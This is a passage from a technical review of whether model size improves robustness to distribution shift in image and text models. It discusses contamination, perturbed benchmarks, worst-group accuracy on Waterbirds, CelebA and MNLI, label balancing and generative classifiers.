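A test at 20 steps would have suggested severe losses. By 80 steps, exam and programming scores were above where they started, while scores on following instructions and avoiding misconceptions were still lower. Andreassen and colleagues found the reverse pattern in image models, where robustness peaked early and then declined. The two experiments measure different things, since programming is a different task from mathematics, not a shifted version of it. But the result shows that the effect of fine-tuning depends on when researchers measure it and what they test.

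In-context learning may also be less robust than the results on question answering suggest. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow artificial grammar rules. Researchers can calculate how far a formal test language is from the one the model learned, and can be sure the model has not seen it before. Fine-tuning did better on the language the model had learned. On five other languages, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the nearest one. The researchers did not find the same out-of-distribution pattern in natural language. They point out that natural-language datasets separate familiar from unfamiliar tasks poorly and that models may have seen the test questions.

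### What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web

A prompted language model has no fine-tuning dataset to define what is in-distribution. Its training text covers much of the web, including film reviews, news articles, encyclopedia entries and often the benchmarks themselves. If a test question appears in the training text, which researchers call contamination, the model can answer it from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

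Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in BOSS. They write that nobody knows which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for large language models, and that the only certain shift is to data released after a model's training text ends. But a question the model has never seen can still resemble its training data.

Talman (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gives evidence for treating them separately. He removed the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of a model's above-chance performance remained. If chance is 33%, a model that falls from 93% to 63% has kept half. A model that keeps much of its performance is probably using some other cue, because the label often cannot be worked out without the nouns. Across eight large language models and a group of fine-tuned encoders, every system that answered directly kept 36 to 72% on MNLI but 14 to 29% on ANLI, regardless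 of model size.

Talman found no link between signs that a model had been exposed to MNLI and how much of its performance it kept when nouns were removed, which is evidence against memorisation as the explanation. He then wrote 368 new pairs that no model could have seen. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on new pairs in MNLI's style than on new pairs without its cues. So a model can exploit the habits of a dataset's writers without having memorised the dataset, and leaving out fine-tuning does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

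Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, use "OOD" much more loosely, to mean text that a language model wrote by expanding web passages about concepts from existing benchmarks. They trained models with 193 million to 6.2 billion parameters on the same data and found that predictions of this text improved smoothly with model size. This trend is useful for forecasting benchmark scores, but it does not show that larger models are more robust, because any improvement in predicting ordinary text could produce it.

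### Known problems with new names, numbers and wording

Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by altering problems with known answers. For example, they can change "How many pencils does Mia have in 5 boxes of 12?" to "How many pencils does Omar have in 7 boxes of 9?" A model that can multiply should solve both, but one that has only memorized "60" will solve only the original.

The drop in score between the two versions still mixes memory with robustness. Let *r* be the share of the original problems that a model would solve without having seen them, *m* the extra share it solves from memory, and *f* the share it loses because of the alteration. Then

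$$\text{drop} = (r + m) - (r - f) = m + f$$

Only *f* concerns robustness. For example, a hypothetical small model might have *r* = 60%, *m* = 2% and *f* = 8%, and a large one *r* = 80%, *m* = 10% and *f* = 4%. The large model loses half as much to the alteration, but its measured score drops 14 points, compared with 10 for the small model. If larger models memorize more, this method will make them look less robust than they are. The large model still scores higher on the altered problems, 76% against 52%.

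*MATH-Perturb* (2025) estimates the effect of memorisation by treating two groups of competition problems separately. One group comes from the public training set of the MATH benchmark, which developers often use to train models, and the other from its test set. Simple alterations to the problems keep the solution method, and hard ones change it. On the test-set problems, most models scored about as well on simple alterations as on the originals, so memorised answers probably did not inflate their original scores by much. All the models did significantly worse on the hard alterations, but these problems are inherently more difficult.

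An earlier study found relative drops of 58 to 80% on altered MATH problems. *MATH-Perturb* found smaller drops and interprets this as a sign of progress, but the newer models differ from the older ones in more than size.

Families of open models allow a better comparison. The Qwen3 family, for example, runs from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with a consistent pretraining recipe, which is why *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) chose it for tests by size. Three other studies from 2026 report how the drop changes within a family:

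- *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and averaged the results over nine languages.
- *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) made random changes to the wording of prompts.
- *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) left the words alone but split them into unusual tokens before giving them to the model.

| Alteration | Family and parameters | Drop, from smaller to larger model |
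|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Gemma-3: 4, 12 and 27 billion | Widens at each step |
| Names and numbers | GPT-OSS: largest has 120 billion | Narrows |
| Random wording changes | Qwen2.5: 1.5 and 7 billion | 25.0% → 10.2% |
| Random wording changes | Llama: 1 and 8 billion | 10.0% → 12.6% |
| Unusual tokens, mathematics | Qwen3: 4 and 14 billion | 21.1% → 16.2% |

The Qwen3 result is the clearest gain. All the Qwen3 models scored between 44 and 45 on the normal mathematics problems, so a different starting score can't explain the larger model's smaller drop. The larger model is more robust by any of the usual measures. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have raised the normal scores, which barely changed with size. Unusual tokens are the closest thing in these tests to the damaged pictures on which larger image models improved most clearly. The researchers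 describe the gains as comparatively modest, with diminishing returns at larger sizes.

The Llama result is weak evidence in the other direction. The drop for the 1-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant, and the two models come from different releases. Also, if a model rarely succeeds, its score can't fall far. For this reason, *MathRobust-LV* (2025), a test of reworded mathematics problems, warns against treating a low-scoring model as robust because its score changes little.

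The Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS results are harder to reconcile because both families faced the same alterations. *MGSM-Pro* concludes that robustness depends on factors other than size, perhaps the training recipe. The drop could also be wider in the larger Gemma models because they remember more of the original problems, as in the invented example, but comparing scores on the original and altered problems cannot show whether this is the cause.

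The drop in accuracy also depends on how heavily the problems are altered. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), most models' accuracy fell roughly linearly with heavier alteration, and alterations that involved numbers lowered it more. Drops from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for models of the same size.

Outside mathematics, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested Qwen3 document-search models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Varying the queries generally reduced search quality less in the larger models.

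The differences look much bigger when researchers compare models from different families. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into partly worked solutions and asked models to continue. Accuracy fell by 58% for a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters, 56% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 35% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, but by only 3% for Qwen3 with 235 billion. This fits the idea that BERT-sized models were too small. But the large models also had different training, and noticing someone else's mistake is a different skill from solving an altered problem.

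Researchers cannot rank the results for closed models by size. *Prompt PerturbAItions* found a drop of 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but their developers have not published the parameter counts. In *MGSM-Pro*, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters was more robust than GPT-4.1. Whether that counts for or against a benefit from size depends on which of the two is larger. Even a published count can be ambiguous. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, so it could count as either the largest model in a comparison or a medium-sized one.

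## What happens when image and text models are tested in the same way

The image and text tests in the 2020 comparison differ in at least five ways besides the kind of data. The table shows the ImageNet-C results beside those for BERT and ALBERT.

| | Images (ImageNet-C) | Text (BERT and ALBERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | From scratch on ImageNet | Pretraining on general text, then fine-tuning on one source |
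| Model sizes | Several families, mostly under 100 million parameters | BERT with 110 and 340 million parameters, plus ALBERT |
| Measure | Error on corrupted images, and the rise in error over clean images | Generalization gap |
| Room for improvement | A gap of about 37 points for ResNet-50 | Losses under 7 points for BERT Base on all but one pair of sources |
| Kind of shift | Artificial damage to the input | Changes of topic, genre, length or source |

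Any of the four explanations could account for a contrast between the fields even if size affected both equally. A matched test would use the same training method, range of sizes, measure and kind of shift for both. The expected result depends on which of the four explanations is right, or whether the two fields really do differ.

| Explanation | Prediction for a matched test |
|---|---|
| The measure | Larger models score higher on shifted data in both fields, but only about as high as their in-distribution scores predict |
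| Pretraining data | Size helps little in either field unless the models have enough pretraining data |
| The kind of shift | Size has the same effect in both fields on the same kind of shift |
| Fine-tuning and small models | Size helps little in either field when the models are small and fully fine-tuned |
| A real difference | Size helps image models more than text models even when everything else matches |

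No study found so far matches all five features. The closest ones test spurious correlations, because the same design works for pictures and sentences.

### Rare groups in pictures and sentences

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, divided each dataset into groups by the correct label and a misleading cue, then measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst, called worst-group accuracy. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, the label is "waterbird" or "landbird" and the cue is the background. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a model that relies on the background fails on waterbirds over land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy the model would have if every test picture came from its worst group.

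The text dataset was MNLI, where words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence usually go with the label "contradiction". Two other tasks used celebrity photographs from CelebA. The accuracies below are for ordinary training, and the last column shows the effect of using a larger pretrained model.

| Task | Cue | Rarest group | Training examples in that group | Worst-group accuracy | Effect of size |
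|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | 39.5% | Improvement |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | 58.4% | No clear change |
| CelebA, lipstick | Earrings | Earrings, no lipstick | 4,516 of 162,770 | Not reported | No clear change |
| MNLI | Negation | "Implies" with negation | 1,483 of 205,357 | 67.5% | Improvement |

Pham and colleagues varied the depth of ResNet, VGG and BERT, and the width of ResNet-18, BERT and MobileNet (a design for phones and other small devices). They started some models from pretrained parameters and others from random ones, and trained all of them to minimise the average training loss without information about the groups.

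Among pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily with size on both Waterbirds and MNLI. On Waterbirds, it was about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18, though the paper does not specify whether that means percentage points or a share of ResNet-18's error. The MNLI results by size appear only in charts. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

With the same training method, measure and kind of shift, BERT benefited from size on MNLI, while image models benefited on one of two datasets. The rarity of the worst group does not explain this difference between datasets. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training pictures and the rarest MNLI group makes up 0.7% of its training pairs, but larger models helped only on MNLI.

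These results do not settle whether larger models rely less on the cue, because Pham and colleagues did not compare models at equal average accuracy. They also used the same settings, including the learning rate, for every model size within a series, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

Increasing model size also helped less than changing the training objective. In published results, group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, reaches worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA hair colour and 77.7% on MNLI. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available and larger pretrained models otherwise.

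### Why larger models can do worse on rare groups

A year earlier, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had reported that larger models did worse on the rarest group. Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit all its training examples. They used Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task, but trained the models to minimise a reweighted loss:

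$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of model *w* on one example, and $\hat{p}_{g_i}$ is the share of the training data in that example's group. Examples from rare groups therefore get more weight. A photograph of a blond man in CelebA has a weight of 162,770/1,387, or about 117, which is 29 times the average weight.

On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the widest ones, which fitted all their training data, had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers on top of a fixed ResNet-18, sized by their number of random features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and models large enough to fit every training example had errors of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, average error fell as the models grew.

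Sagawa and colleagues propose memorisation as the explanation. A small model that identifies blond hair by gender gets the heavily weighted blond men wrong and lacks the capacity to memorise them, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like. A large model can use gender for most people and memorise the few exceptions. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the extra weight on blond men no longer matters. But memorising particular blond men does not help it recognise new ones.

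They made this precise for a linear classifier with one informative feature, one cue and many noise features that it can use to memorise examples. When such a classifier can fit all its training data, training ends at the solution with the smallest weights. Memorising an example requires extra weight. For suitable constants *a*, *b* and *c*, some classifier that uses the cue and ignores the informative feature satisfies the inequality on the left, while every classifier that does the reverse satisfies the one on the right:

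$$\|w_{\text{cue}}\|^2 \le a + b\,\frac{n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

$n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of exceptions to the cue, *n* is the number of training examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that uses the informative feature must memorise a fixed share of all the examples if that feature is noisier than the cue. When exceptions are rare enough, relying on the cue requires smaller weights overall, so training favours it.

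In simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, but the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When only half the examples followed the cue, large models did better than all the small ones.

This suggested discarding examples from the common groups until all groups were the same size. When models were trained this way, worst-group error fell as they grew. A large model trained on 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting.

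The conflict with Pham and colleagues therefore comes mostly from the training objective. Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues also found high worst-group error at every size. When Pham and colleagues repeated the two experiments with ordinary training, worst-group error fell slightly with size on CelebA and settled at around 50% on Waterbirds. Reweighting helped small models, but this benefit disappeared in large ones. The starting point also differed. Pham and colleagues saw the benefit from size when fine-tuning a whole pretrained network, which neither of the earlier experiments did.

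### Balancing the labels

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) made a second comparison of image and text models in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned six sizes of the image network ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of BERT on MNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, where the misleading cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The models had 3.4 to 101 million parameters, and each result is an average over three runs.

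They suspected that unequal numbers of examples per label were distorting earlier results. Non-blond people outnumber blond people 5.7 to 1 in CelebA, and CivilComments has a ratio of 7.9 to 1 between its two labels. The labels in MNLI are already balanced. Balancing labels does not require anyone to know the groups, and LaBonte and colleagues compared several ways of doing it:

- Subsetting discards examples with the more common label.
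- Upsampling shows examples with the rarer label more often.
- Upweighting gives those examples more weight in the loss.
- A mixture discards some of the common examples and then upsamples the rest.

The best way to balance the classes depends on whether the rare group has the rarer label. Subsetting works well on CelebA because blond men have the rarer label, so it discards none of them. On Waterbirds, it also discards pictures of landbirds over water, which are already scarce. Upsampling and upweighting failed on CelebA and CivilComments after long training, probably because the models memorised the few examples they saw repeatedly.

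Larger image and text models usually had higher worst-group accuracy when the method was suitable. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among those that did not. When the labels were unbalanced or the method was unsuitable, larger models had the same or lower worst-group accuracy, with the largest drops on CivilComments.

Results differed as much between the two text datasets as between text and images. On MNLI, no BERT model fit all the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose greatly with size. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once models were large enough to fit all the training data, while on both image datasets it kept rising beyond that point. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain this difference, and two datasets per field are too few to show that images and text behave differently.

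They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced labels. On Waterbirds, the benefit from size became much larger. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did outperform smaller ones, so whether size helps can depend on the network's design, even when the images and the shift stay the same.

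As in the earlier study, part of the gain may come from general competence. The smallest models had only a few million parameters, and a 40-point rise from such a low starting point is weak evidence of greater robustness at equal accuracy. The largest model was also much smaller than BERT Large, so the study does not repeat the step from Base to Large that the 2020 claim is based on.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

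All these models are discriminative classifiers, which estimate the probability of a label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier instead learns how likely an input is given each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and chooses the label by Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a language model on comments that each began with a marker for the label. To classify a new comment, they tried each marker and chose the one that made the comment's words most probable. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They added noise to an image and chose the label that helped the model remove the noise most accurately.

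The reasoning is that a discriminative classifier can stop learning once a cue gives the right answer on most examples, while a generative one has to account for everything in the input, including the features that remain reliable under a shift. Li and colleagues trained both kinds from scratch. The table gives accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. FMoW consists of satellite images, and its test images also come from a different period than its training images.

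| Dataset | Discriminative: ID → shifted or worst group | Generative: ID → shifted or worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 → 32.2 | 96.8 → 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 → 50.5 | 91.2 → 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 → 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 → 27.5 | 62.8 → 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 → 53.3 | 79.8 → 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better under all five shifts, though on CivilComments this came with a loss of almost 11 points in ordinary accuracy.

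Size affected discriminative and generative classifiers differently. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 did not improve the discriminative classifiers on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW the gains stopped at ResNet-101. Larger generative classifiers did significantly better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and under the shift. But on Camelyon17, a generative classifier did worse on data from the new hospital than one with less than a fifth as many parameters. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited training data. Results on Camelyon17 are also noisy, so this result needs to be replicated.

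Li and colleagues conclude that discriminative classifiers make poor use of extra capacity. For image models trained from scratch, this agrees with Pham and colleagues. They don't have the evidence to show it for text, because on CivilComments they varied the size of the generative classifiers but not of the discriminative ones. In their closest text experiment, they kept the network and its size fixed and changed only the training objective, which raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%.

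A language model that answers a prompt usually predicts a label given the text, which is again $p(y \mid x)$. It is then not a generative classifier in this sense, so it may not show these gains.

### Natural shifts and prompts

For natural distribution shifts, the best comparison between vision and language comes from separate studies that used the same measure, effective robustness. In 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* raised the question of whether zero-shot language models would show the same robustness as zero-shot CLIP. Awadalla and colleagues later tested this in question answering and judged the overall trends to be similar to those in image classification. Results on model size were also similar, with no strong link between size and effective robustness among fully fine-tuned BERT or GPT-2 models or, as Fang and colleagues note, among CLIP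 models.

In text, size appears to help more when models are prompted. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested four models from the GPT-3 series on film reviews. The prompt contained labelled reviews from one dataset, with the usual labels replaced by unrelated words, and the models had to label reviews from another dataset. When the datasets differed, accuracy fell by up to 36% for the small models and by 4% for the second-largest, and did not change significantly for the largest. The unrelated labels make this an unusual task, and the experiment has no counterpart with images.

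### A different meaning of "shift"

One recent result seems to show a difference between images and text directly. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text and captioned images, and fitted a formula to their losses. One part of the formula, which they call the distribution shift, shrinks with model size for captions but not for text:

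$$\Delta L = \pm\, B_0\, N^{-\gamma}\, \rho(R)\, \Phi(D)$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *R* is the share of image data in the later stage of training, and *D* is the length of that stage. $B_0$ sets the overall size of the effect, and $\rho$ and $\Phi$ rise from 0 towards 1 as *R* and *D* grow. The fitted exponent $\gamma$ was 0.5 for captions, so a model four times as large has half the shift. For text, it was 0.02, which the researchers rounded to zero.

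But the shift here is a change in the training mixture. The term measures how loss on text and captions changes when image data enter training, and the test data come from the same kinds of sources as the training data. For captions, the term is negative, so concentrating the image data late in training helps, though less as models grow. For text, it is positive, so the effect is harmful.

The training runs show the same pattern. As models grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, the difference in caption loss between mixing in images from the start and adding them at the end fell from 0.159 to 0.095, while the difference in text loss barely changed, from 2.904 to 2.828. Liew and colleagues provide some evidence that larger models forget text just as readily as smaller ones when they switch to image data, but no evidence about whether larger models handle unfamiliar text or pictures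 better.

### Which predictions hold

Larger models generally handled spurious correlations better in both language and vision, contrary to the prediction that the two fields really differ. Larger pretrained models improved on MNLI (text) as well as Waterbirds (images), and larger generative classifiers improved on comments as well as satellite images. The exceptions, CelebA with ResNets and Camelyon17 with generative classifiers, are both in vision, where the 2020 contrast suggests scaling should help.

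The evidence partly supports the pretraining explanation. Size helped pretrained ResNets and BERT models but not versions trained from scratch on the same small datasets. However, ResNets of all sizes were pretrained on the same images, so size can help without more pretraining data. On ImageNet-C, size also helped networks with no pretraining. The benefit of size may depend on having enough data for the larger model to use, whether from pretraining or from the task itself.

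Full fine-tuning of small models did not always hide the benefit, which contradicts the strong form of that explanation. The weaker form fits well, because balancing the labels could by itself turn a flat or falling trend into a rising one. Hendrycks and colleagues did not vary details like this when they fine-tuned BERT.

The kind of shift is not enough to predict whether larger models will be more robust. Waterbirds and CelebA both test a spurious correlation in photographs, but larger ResNets improved only on Waterbirds. The explanation that the result depends on how robustness is measured is consistent with the higher worst-group accuracy in both fields and with the similar results for effective robustness under natural shifts. Its main prediction has not been tested for rare groups, because neither Pham and colleagues nor LaBonte and colleagues compared model sizes at equal average accuracy.

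None of these studies tests image and text models on damaged inputs, such as blurred photographs and misspelled sentences, so there could still be a real difference between the fields on such inputs.
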